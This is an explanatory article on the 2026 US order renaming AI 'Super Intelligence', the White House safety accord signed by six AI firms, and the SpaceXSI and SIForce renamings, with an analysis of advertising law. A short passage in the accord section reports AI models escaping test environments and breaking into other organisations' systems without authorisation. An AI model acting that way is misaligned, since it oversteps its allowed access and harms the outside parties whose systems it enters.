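# How US technology companies adopted the name "Super Intelligence" in autumn 2026

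## The White House order to say "Super Intelligence", and whom it bound

Super Intelligence (SI) is the name that US President Donald Trump's administration has used for artificial intelligence (AI) since September 2026. Trump announced the change in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. A week later he made it policy with an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. The order did not apply to private companies, but several large ones adopted the name anyway. By 10 October, Elon Musk had promised to rename his AI business SpaceXAI, the software company Salesforce had renamed a product, and the chipmaker Nvidia had used the new name in announcing $1 billion for American science.

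Trump had already renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America in federal usage, and the Department of Defense the Department of War, by order. The new name for AI posed an added difficulty because people in the field already used almost the same word, "superintelligence", for something else.

### The older word

Before September 2026, "superintelligence", one word in lower case, meant a hypothetical machine intellect well beyond human ability. Companies differ over the details. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a Newsweek article (Giella, 2026), quotes a typical definition from Guy Zidkia, founder of the company mylo AI, who describes superintelligence as intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field".

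This standard is demanding because a system must outperform the best people in nearly every field. A system that did every job as well as an average professional would not meet it, and neither would a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else.

People mostly use the word "superintelligence" when discussing danger and control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He thinks such systems are coming soon. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, defines the word in much the same way but holds that no current system is anywhere near meeting that definition. Trump's order does not depend on that opinion.

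The administration's term, "Super Intelligence", covers everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, from the most capable chatbot to simple software such as spam filters. In careful writing, the space and capital letters distinguish it from the older word "superintelligence", but the two sound the same in speech. When Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence, he was using the older word. Someone who had learned the term from a federal website could reasonably think he wanted to ban all artificial intelligence.

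### From the UN speech to the order

A few days before the UN speech, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence as a new name for AI. He wrote that many people thought the words "Artificial Intelligence" were inaccurate and "very ineloquent". "Super" was not among the options listed in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026).

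Trump took the name to the UN in New York on 22 September 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the speeches by asking for more oversight of AI and warning against killer robots. Trump spoke less than an hour later. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control artificial intelligence and then renamed it, according to the Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026): "Now here and after officially called super intelligence, changing the name." He said the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake, it's actually amazing", and added that people have to be careful with it. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that day that US government documents would use the new name.

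The leaders who spoke after Trump kept saying "artificial intelligence". Trump himself still used the old name in his speech, when he mocked people who believe that "AI is going to kill us all". Borenstein's article uses two spellings of the new name, which sound the same when spoken. It has "super intelligence" in Trump's announcement and "superintelligence" in another remark from the same speech.

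Trump's reason has some merit as a complaint about English. "Artificial" can mean "made by people", as in an artificial lake, but it can also mean "sham", as in an artificial smile. This is a reason to drop "artificial", but not to prefer "super" in particular. The administration gave a reason for "super" only later, in the order.

In the speech, Trump also paired the name with a policy of opposing international control of the technology. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, had been calling for more regulation. The next day Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued at the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that might hold back innovation, and pointed to American work on testing models and on cybersecurity.

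After the speech, Trump held another vote on Truth Social, between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won with 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which found no other consultation cited in the order. It is hard to see what the poll could have decided, since the voters were Trump's followers who chose to take part, and he had already told the General Assembly that the name was official.

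### The order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September, and the White House published it that evening as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

In the order's opening passages, the White House argues that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" (as quoted by Giella) when people first spoke of artificial intelligence. That was in 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used the phrase in a proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College. According to the order, the most capable current systems do much more than imitate pieces of human intelligence, and so they increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) also criticizes the old name, saying it implies that the tools only copy human thinking.

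The fullest account of the order's instructions is in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, a note to clients dated 2 October from the law firm Wiley Rein (2026).

Departments and agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not itself law. Mills quotes stronger wording, that the executive branch will "no longer acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies.

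Under the order, existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, as do earlier presidential actions and technical documents, unless an agency, the president or Congress changes them later. Agencies must comply only to the "maximum extent permitted by law", a phrase that Stanciuc takes as an admission that the order may not reach very far. The phrase has a practical effect because a president cannot amend a statute by executive order, and Congress has set some names by statute, including that of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee.

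The order defines Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a section of federal law that comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That section defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Such systems use information from machines and people to perceive their surroundings, turn those perceptions into a model by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options.

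Trump gave his science adviser, Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose wording for a law defining SI. Kratsios was to consult the heads of other agencies and consider whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI. He was also to recommend anything else the executive branch would need to put the definition into use.

The statutory definition sets no minimum level of ability. It doesn't compare machines with people, let alone with the best human minds, and it doesn't require a system to be good at more than one task. A bank's program for predicting which borrowers will default fits the definition, as does the software that recommends films on a streaming service. Both became Super Intelligence in federal usage on 29 September, with no change to their code.

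In January 2025, Trump signed an order on AI policy that took its definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same subsection as the September 2026 order (Federal Register, 2025). The later order therefore gave a new label to the same set of technologies. Wiley Rein also concludes that the change in terminology does not change what federal law covers unless Congress amends the statutes.

The order's opening passages describe the most advanced systems as going far beyond what people once imagined, but they do so to explain why Trump wanted the change. They set no test that a system has to pass, and the definition doesn't refer back to them. The definition also covers every default predictor and film recommender in the country, although the reasons given for the change concern only a handful of frontier models. Even read generously, the passages don't assert that any existing system outdoes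 the best humans in nearly every field, so it is a misreading to take the order as an official finding that superintelligence had arrived.

On 4 December Trump was still defending the name as a description, calling it "a much more accurate term" than artificial intelligence and saying the technology "might be too super" at times. The order's definition, though, applies the term SI to everything that counted as AI, whether or not the name is accurate.

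Kratsios's task is the only part of the order that could have changed this. A law that reserved "Super Intelligence" for systems above some level of ability would give the two federal terms different meanings, and the new one might then move closer to the older technical meaning. Simply replacing the old term with the new one would not change what it covers. Either change would need a vote in Congress, since a proposal from the science adviser has no legal force by itself. Wiley Rein expects any new definition to affect the CHIPS and Science Act, along with the laws that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy.

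### Who had to comply

The order binds the executive branch of the federal government. Congress and the courts can use whatever words they like, and so can the states. (California's governor promptly told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".)

The order does not bind private firms. Trump addressed its instructions to departments and agencies, so a company can keep printing "AI" on its products without breaking any rule. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) mentions a separate, voluntary agreement that technology executives signed on the same day, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Stanciuc describes pages that Trump posted under the order's title, with the signatures of six technology leaders next to his own, but those signatures appear to belong to the accord. There is no good reason to think that the executives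 co-signed the order, and their signatures would not have extended it to their companies anyway.

Federal contractors come closest to being bound by the order, but their existing contracts keep the old wording. Wiley Rein expects agencies to start writing "SI" in new guidance and in solicitations, which invite companies to bid for government work. By 2 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes voluntary standards for AI, had posted a notice that it was updating its communications. A company that sells to the government would therefore see the term regularly and might find it convenient to use it too. Convenience is much weaker than a legal duty, however, and there are also practical reasons to keep "artificial intelligence". International standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes nearly all use that term, and Wiley Rein warned its clients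 that problems could follow if federal language diverged from them.

Trump later called people who still said "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". The remark had no legal effect, but it was political pressure that a chief executive would probably notice. He also used the new name for a group that was to coordinate federal AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. From then on, companies with business before the government had practical reasons to know the term, whether or not they chose to use it.

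### SI.gov

The White House also used the name on a website, SI.gov, billed as the official home of the country's work to lead the world in SI. Its home page is titled *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The small site has a page on teaching schoolchildren and their teachers about SI, and another for the Presidential SI Challenge, a competition for students and schools that First Lady Melania Trump promotes. It also links to a pledge under which companies commit resources to educating young Americans.

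The home page also displays three of Trump's executive orders that predate the name. Two, from 23 July 2025, deal with permits for data centres and with exports of American technology, which the site now calls "The American SI Stack". The third, from 24 November 2025, created the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science through the national laboratories. SI.gov now calls it an "SI-for-Science initiative". These orders were ordinary AI policy when Trump signed them, so the site is further evidence that the name covers technology that already existed.

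An older site, AI.gov, stayed online with new wording. By 13 October its home page, titled *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, referred to a race for dominance in super intelligence, but its menu of initiatives still listed "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge". America.gov, a portal for public services, is separate from both sites. Open Magazine's *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) explains that Trump unveiled it on 29 September under a different order.

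The launch date of SI.gov bears on what the companies were reacting to. The White House does not seem to have announced one, and the earliest known copy of the site dates from 13 October. The site's images sit in a folder whose identifier begins with 6accf825. The hosting service appears to use a common database format in which the first eight characters record the creation time in seconds since the start of 1970, written in base 16. That would put the folder's creation shortly after 15:00 UTC on 12 October 2026. The same decoding dates the preview picture for shared links to about forty minutes later.

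This is an inference from file names, but the same decoding gives a plausible date for the portrait of Trump on AI.gov: 23 July 2025, the day he signed the orders on data centres and exports, when the White House would likely have been updating the page. SI.gov therefore most likely went live on 12 or 13 October. An earlier version could have existed on another server, but no trace of one has been found.

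The main corporate moves date from 4 to 10 October, before the website appeared, so the companies were responding to the order and to the president's statements. However, AI.gov's logo files with the words "SI GOV" date from 6 October by the same method, a week after the order, so the White House may have put the new branding on its old site before Nvidia and Salesforce acted.

### Dates

- **22 September 2026:** Trump tells the UN General Assembly that the United States will call AI "super intelligence".
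- **23 September:** Kratsios sets out the administration's position at the UN Security Council.
- **Between 22 and 29 September:** Trump's followers on Truth Social prefer "super" to "superior".
- **29 September:** Trump signs the naming order. Technology executives sign the accord, and Trump unveils America.gov.
- **4 October:** News of the Super Intelligence Force appears.
- **4 to 10 October:** The main corporate moves take place, among them Nvidia's announcement on 8 October and the renaming of Salesforce's product on 9 October.
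- **6 October:** Probable date of the "SI GOV" logo files on AI.gov.
- **12 October:** Probable date on which the White House set up SI.gov.
- **13 October:** Date of the earliest known copy of SI.gov.

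## What company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September

On the day he signed the naming order, Trump hosted a lunch for the heads of large AI companies in the East Room of the White House. Leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise to put safety controls on their most capable models and to hire outsiders to assess those controls.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI had become part of SpaceX. Trump also signed. Brockman is OpenAI's president. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the keynote speech at the company's developer conference that day (Basu, 2026, *Trump's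 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which probably explains why he did not sign.

Two days after the lunch, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had also attended, but that neither company had signed. The accord therefore did not include two of the largest companies in the business, although Zuckerberg told reporters outside that it was one "the whole industry could come to".

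The idea seems to have been Zuckerberg's. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced it to a conversation he had at the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, where he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent round a draft before the lunch, and Huang gathered support among the guests. This account rests on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment, but Politico confirmed it with five sources of its own. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text. If the account is right, the head of a company that would have to keep these terms wrote the first draft, and the government did not dictate them.

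### The promises

Trump posted the accord and a page of signatures on Truth Social late that evening. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" but describes the same four points. Mascellino (2026) gives the fullest account of them in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The points apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

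Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend). The monitoring covers both training and deployment, and includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Recent incidents prompted that clause. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

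An internal team is to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems the team finds. The company also has to bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls. An independent committee of its board of directors is to receive reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and to make sure that the company deals with what they report.

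Besides these four steps, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. The text also says that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

In September none of this had a date. The scheme includes plenty of checks, but their results go no further than the company's own directors. Mascellino lists no duty to publish an audit or show it to the government, so an outsider could not easily tell whether a company had kept its word.

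It is also unclear how much the accord changed. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised them before. The board committee may be the most useful part. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee of directors with its own reports from staff and auditors might have heard such warnings even if the executives ignored them, though it might not have acted on them.

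After the lunch, Trump said the executives had also agreed to win over opponents of data centres by giving more money to local schools or working to reduce energy costs. This promise is not one of the accord's four steps.

### What "morally binding" meant

Signing the accord was voluntary and imposed no new regulatory requirements. If Meta, for example, never hired an auditor, it would break its promise but would not violate any rule created by the accord. The text sets no penalties, and the White House announced no means of enforcement.

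Trump nevertheless told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". He does not seem to have defined the phrase, but his other remarks that day suggest that he was relying on the companies' sense of honour and pressure from one another. He praised their "tremendous self-policing" and compared the document to a constitution. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that they were "going to be policing each other".

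Neither description fits the text very well. A constitution is law, and courts enforce it. Under the accord, each company checks itself, with auditors it has hired, rather than policing the others. The rivals come together only at regular meetings, which are for writing standards, not inspecting one another's models.

Trump's reason for keeping government inspectors out was that the models are so complex. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said. He expected law enforcement to catch people who misused them, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that advertised a safety promise while ignoring it might conceivably face a case. Such a case would punish the deception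 but would not make any company hire an auditor.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which he said would build on the agreement, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

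*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance, in remarks on the day of the lunch, welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump had promised earlier that day never to "stifle" the technology's growth. Johnson also offered little prospect of a law, telling reporters that progress in the technology had made the proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

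### Criticism and replies

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the whole approach. He argued that only "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" could reduce the harm, because developers racing each other are making unsafe decisions while the American people suffer the consequences. If he is right, a voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it matters most, because a developer that stops to fix a dangerous model loses ground to competitors that the accord doesn't force to stop. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was also sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected the harm to grow as models improve.

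On 6 November Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, made a narrower complaint in *Schellman CEO*, alleging a "giant loophole" in the deal and asking who audits the AI auditors (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The accord borrows its structure from corporate accounting, where a listed company has internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee on its board. But American law also requires listed companies to publish their audited accounts, and a public board sets standards for the audit firms and inspects them. Mascellino's account of the accord contains no equivalent of either rule. A company could hire a lenient evaluator, keep the findings private and still say it had kept its promise.

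Most of the signatories did not claim that the accord was enough. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it "a start". Amodei, who had been calling for slower development of the most powerful models, added that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, sounded more satisfied and said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

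Huang came closest to answering Pascal. He said that trust and innovation do not conflict, and that "safety is how trust is earned". Companies need customers to trust them, so they have their own reason to be careful. The day before the lunch, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns with no accord in force, which gives his argument some support. But OpenAI needed its customers' trust just as much in the months when, by the New York Times's account, its executives were ignoring warnings. The case for enforcement is that self-interest evidently works only some of the time, and nobody at the White House claimed that the accord provided any enforcement.

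### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, the companies' representatives met the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force and agreed on a schedule, their first known joint step under the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule, based on a White House statement. The table below matches its five steps to the September promises.

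| Promise in September | Step agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checking team | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
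| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The steps are modest. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of the year, but the audit has no deadline. It has to announce a timeline for its controls, and can presumably choose a slow one. The wording about the internal team may be looser than before. In September the team's job was to check that the controls worked, whereas a team that will "monitor model safety" could be the people who run the controls.

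*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the White House described all of these as commitments the companies "will aim" to meet. The controls are supposed to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined. The companies will also announce roadmaps for handling cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, and will deal with the Force through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, rather than individually.

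Semafor's original report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still calls the accord "nonbinding" but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. That seems about right. The companies had no deadlines in September. There is still no penalty for missing one, but journalists can now ask six companies on 1 January whether they have an auditor, and who it is. By 6 December, none of the six appears to have named an auditor under the accord.

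### Whether signatories had to use the new name

The accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, and Mascellino notes that it uses Trump's new term. The promises he describes concern controls, audits, a board committee and meetings on standards, and none concerns vocabulary. So the accord does not appear to require signatories to rename products or stop saying "AI".

Huang still used the term "AI" when he spoke to reporters after the lunch about advancing "the capabilities of AI" and "the safety of AI".

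The accord's promises apply only to companies with frontier models, a much smaller group than the makers of everything the federal term covers.

This makes the accord useful for judging what companies did over the next two weeks. Signatories made written commitments that others can later check, at least in principle, whereas a company that renames a product promises nothing about how the product will behave. A company could do either without the other. Of the two businesses that announced new names, Musk's had signed the accord and Salesforce had not.

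## Musk and Benioff rename products, 4 to 9 October

Elon Musk seems to have been the first head of a large company to promise a name change. On Sunday 4 October, five days after he signed the accord, he said SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company SpaceX, would become SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the decision to Trump's push for the term "super intelligence".

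Musk promised to rename SpaceXAI in a reply on X, which he owns. TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that he had posted "No more AI" and said SI was better, and that another user then asked about renaming SpaceXAI. "Yes, we will make that change," he answered. He gave no date, according to The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026).

Musk had only said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, although the headline of Chu (2026), *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, suggested that the change had already happened. The unit was called xAI before it joined SpaceX and had taken the name SpaceXAI only in July, so SpaceXSI would be its third name of the year.

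Trump increased the pressure on Thursday 8 October, when he wrote on Truth Social that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" Taken literally, this included Congress, whose statutes use the phrase, and several executives who had eaten lunch with Trump the week before.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, made his announcement the next day. "The era of Super Intelligence is here. AIForce is officially SIForce," he wrote on X, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce as Trump’s AI rebrand spreads*. The first sentence closely follows the title of Trump's order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. (Salesforce had until then spelled the product AIforce, with a small f.)

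Musk made his promise four days before the "enemy" post, so he can't have been responding to it. Benioff might have been, since the gap was only one day, but Salesforce could have settled on the name earlier in the week.

Benioff renamed one platform, and the company is still called Salesforce. His two sentences concern only the name. Neither Stan nor The News International reports any change to the software, its price or customers' contracts. A new name alone would not normally change an existing AIForce customer's rights or bill.

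### What the product does

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to track their customers, sales and complaints. Traditionally, salespeople opened Salesforce and clicked through its screens to find or change a record. AIForce lets them do the same work from another program, such as Anthropic's chatbot Claude or Slack, a messaging service that Salesforce owns.

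AIForce gives Claude access to a company's records, along with the company's rules about what the records mean and who may see them. A sales manager can ask Claude which of her deals are in trouble, then tell it to update a deal or start an approval. The change goes through Salesforce under the permissions she already has. Millward (2026) adds in *Salesforce Dreamforce 2026* that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) can read hundreds of records at once through AIForce. Users can also build their own screens by describing what they want.

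The connections are fairly ordinary software. When it announced a partnership with Anthropic on 26 August, Salesforce (2026) described AIForce as a "trusted enterprise harness" that works through MCP servers, APIs and command-line tools. An API is a set of commands that lets one program use another. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools.

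*Salesforce announces AIforce, unlocking the power of its platform using composable agents* (Dotson, 2026) reports that AIforce launched with Claudeforce, which has 37 ready-made sales skills for use in Claude; Slackforce, a counterpart for Slack; and Agentforce Coworker.

So AIForce is mainly a connecting layer. When the sales manager asks her question in Claude, Anthropic's model does the reasoning, while Salesforce provides the data, the permissions and the means of acting on the answer. Salesforce divided the work the same way in its August announcement, crediting Claude with the "intelligence and reasoning". Salesforce has its own reasoning model, Koa, built with Nvidia, but Millward describes it as part of Agentforce, a separate layer for building and running agents. "Super Intelligence" is therefore a slightly odd name for this product, as "AI" was.

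Salesforce had a commercial reason to put "AI" in the name. Millward reports that the company was trying to dispel concerns that AI tools would make its products obsolete because workers would talk to a chatbot and never open Salesforce. AIForce was the company's answer. Even if people worked inside chatbots, the chatbots would still need the customer data that Salesforce holds. At the launch, Benioff called this shift "an interface revolution" and compared it to the moves from typed commands to graphical screens, then to the web and to mobile phones.

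### A company that often renames things

In October 2025 Salesforce added "Agentforce" to the names of about two dozen products. Its main sales product, Sales Cloud, became Agentforce Sales. Benioff suggested that the company might one day be renamed Agentforce too.

Less than a year later, Salesforce reversed much of this. Dina (2026) checked the company's website on 14 September and found that Agentforce Sales was called Sales Cloud again (*Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names, The Information reports*). The old name still appeared further down the page as the name of a capability. Poor sales don't seem to have been the reason, since Dina reports that Agentforce revenue grew by more than 240%.

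Salesforce unveiled AIForce in the middle of this reversal, on 15 September at Dreamforce, its annual customer conference. It had already used the name in the August announcement with Anthropic.

| Date | Change of name |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Salesforce adds "Agentforce" to about two dozen product names |
| April 2026 | Salesforce unveils Headless 360, tools that let outside AI agents reach customers' data |
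| 26 August 2026 | Salesforce names AIForce in its announcement of Claudeforce |
| By 14 September | Salesforce drops "Agentforce" from some of its biggest products, and Headless 360 Platform becomes Salesforce Platform again |
| 15 September | Salesforce unveils AIForce at Dreamforce |
| 9 October | Benioff says that AIForce is now SIForce |
| 2 December | Salesforce and OpenAI announce ChatGPTforce |

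The name AIForce lasted 24 days from the unveiling, or 44 from the August announcement, which is short even by Salesforce's standards. Customers had little time to get attached to it, so it was probably easy to give up.

### Why they did it

Neither man gave much of a reason for the new name. Musk said SI was better than AI, but the reports of his posts include no explanation of what was better about it. Benioff said the era of Super Intelligence had arrived, which is also the administration's argument for the name.

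Reporters mostly read the changes as deference to the president. Stan described Benioff as the second technology boss that week "to fall in line", and The News International called the two letters a "loyalty test". Stan also reported Business Insider's objection that renaming a product does not show that it meets the usual standard for superintelligence.

The choice of words clearly came from Trump. Salesforce had just launched a product with "AI" in its name and SpaceX had put "AI" in the name of a whole unit in July, yet both changed course within two weeks of his order. Their motives are much harder to determine, because an executive would write the same post whether he wanted to please the president, stay out of trouble, get a day of free publicity or just liked the phrase. SpaceX's AI unit and Salesforce's agent products had also been getting new names every few months, so the renamings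 are weaker evidence of a strong motive than they would be at a business that had kept one name for thirty years.

### What had happened by December

Musk set no deadline for the change, and no confirmation that SpaceX had made it seems to have appeared by early December, two months after he promised it.

Benioff said that his change was already official. The best opportunity to use the new name came on 2 December, when Salesforce (2026) announced ChatGPTforce, a partnership that brings Salesforce's data and workflows into OpenAI's ChatGPT. AIForce was built to make this kind of connection, and in August Salesforce had said that its plugin for Claude was "made possible by AIforce". In explaining how the ChatGPT plugin works, Salesforce credited a "new MCP server" and "trusted agent infrastructure" and mentioned neither AIForce nor SIForce.

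The December announcement uses the older vocabulary throughout. Salesforce calls itself "the #1 AI CRM", and Benioff uses the same phrase in his statement, less than eight weeks after he declared the era of Super Intelligence. The company also refers to OpenAI's "personal AI agents" and promises customers they can use their existing technology "in the AI era".

Salesforce published its quarterly results the same day, and Benioff still used the term "AI". In *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, Wheatley (2026) quotes him praising the company's "agentic applications" and telling analysts about an "incredible acceleration in adoption and consumption of our AI products".

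This does not show that Salesforce has abandoned SIForce. A company can keep a name on part of its website after it stops using the name in announcements, as Salesforce did with Agentforce Sales in September. But Salesforce evidently did not switch from "AI" to "SI" in its general vocabulary, and it passed up an obvious chance to promote the renamed product.

Trademark applications would be firmer evidence of intent than a post on X, because anyone who applies in the United States for a name not yet in use must declare a genuine intention to use it in business. Neither Stan nor The News International mentions an application for SIForce or SpaceXSI, though both reports appeared only a day after Benioff's post. An application would give the owner fairly limited rights, because trademark law doesn't let one seller monopolise the common name for a type of product. If "SI" now means AI, every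 other software company can use it too.

### When a name counts as a claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising under section 5 of the FTC Act, and competitors can sue over false advertising under the Lanham Act. Under both laws, much depends on whether the seller made a factual claim or merely praised the product.

Lawyers call vague praise "puffery". "The best coffee in town" is puffery because no reasonable customer takes it for a test result and no court could decide whether it is true. "Twice the caffeine of our nearest competitor" is a factual claim because someone can measure the caffeine, so the seller needs a reasonable basis before making it.

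Rules against deceptive advertising also apply to product names. In the 1940s the FTC ordered a manufacturer to stop calling a coat the Alpacuna, because buyers could take the name to mean specifically that the cloth contained vicuña, a rare and expensive wool, when it contained none. In 1946 the Supreme Court sent the case back so that the commission could consider a milder remedy, such as adding a few words of explanation to the label.

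Context can also turn praise into a claim. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan by itself was puffery. It became misleading when Papa John's ran it next to advertisements that compared the two companies' sauce and dough. (Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't shown that the misleading message affected what customers bought.)

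The FTC has applied the same principles to AI. In September 2024 it announced a case against DoNotPay, a company that sold an online legal service as "the world's first robot lawyer". Besides that slogan, which might have been defended as a joke, DoNotPay told customers that the service could produce valid legal documents and replace a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a lawyer's work, and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits, and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed like a human professional. The FTC made the settlement final in early 2025.

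The name "robot lawyer" was risky because people know roughly what a lawyer does, so customers and the FTC could compare the product with a real lawyer.

### Applying the test to SIForce

"Super" on its own is a very clear case of puffery, but "Super Intelligence" has two established meanings, and a buyer might have either in mind.

A buyer who reads the name in the government's sense learns only that the product involves AI, which is true but was already clear from the old name. In the older technical sense, the name is a factual claim, at least in principle. Salesforce describes the product as a way to access customer records from inside a chatbot, and nothing in that description supports the claim.

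Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, if an advertisement conveys more than one meaning to reasonable customers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Salesforce therefore could not escape liability simply by pointing to the naming order and saying that it had meant the government's definition, because liability depends on how its customers would understand the name.

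Those customers are businesses, and a business usually tries out software, or at least sees a demonstration, before paying for it. Few of them can have thought that Salesforce had built a machine more intelligent than all of humanity. They could also see that the product had been called AIForce the day before. The FTC would therefore have a weak case based on the name alone. Salesforce would run a much larger risk if it combined the name with a comparison, for example by advertising that SIForce's superhuman intelligence closes more deals than the best salespeople. Like DoNotPay, it would then need tests to support the claim.

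The claims that really bind Salesforce are in the duller parts of its marketing.

| Statement | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|
| The product's name is SIForce | Hardly, unless the advertising around it gives "SI" a specific meaning |
| Claudeforce has 37 ready-made sales skills (Dotson) | Yes, by counting them |
| Outside model providers don't keep business data after answering a question (Millward) | Yes, from contracts, system records and audits |
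| Koa makes three times fewer errors on CRM tasks (Millward) | Yes, if Salesforce names the rival models and the test |
| ChatGPTforce saves one customer over 13,000 hours a year in reporting (Salesforce) | Yes, from that customer's records |

The promise about business data is probably the most important of these. If it turned out to be false, customers could have serious grounds for complaint, whether the product had "AI" or "SI" in its name.

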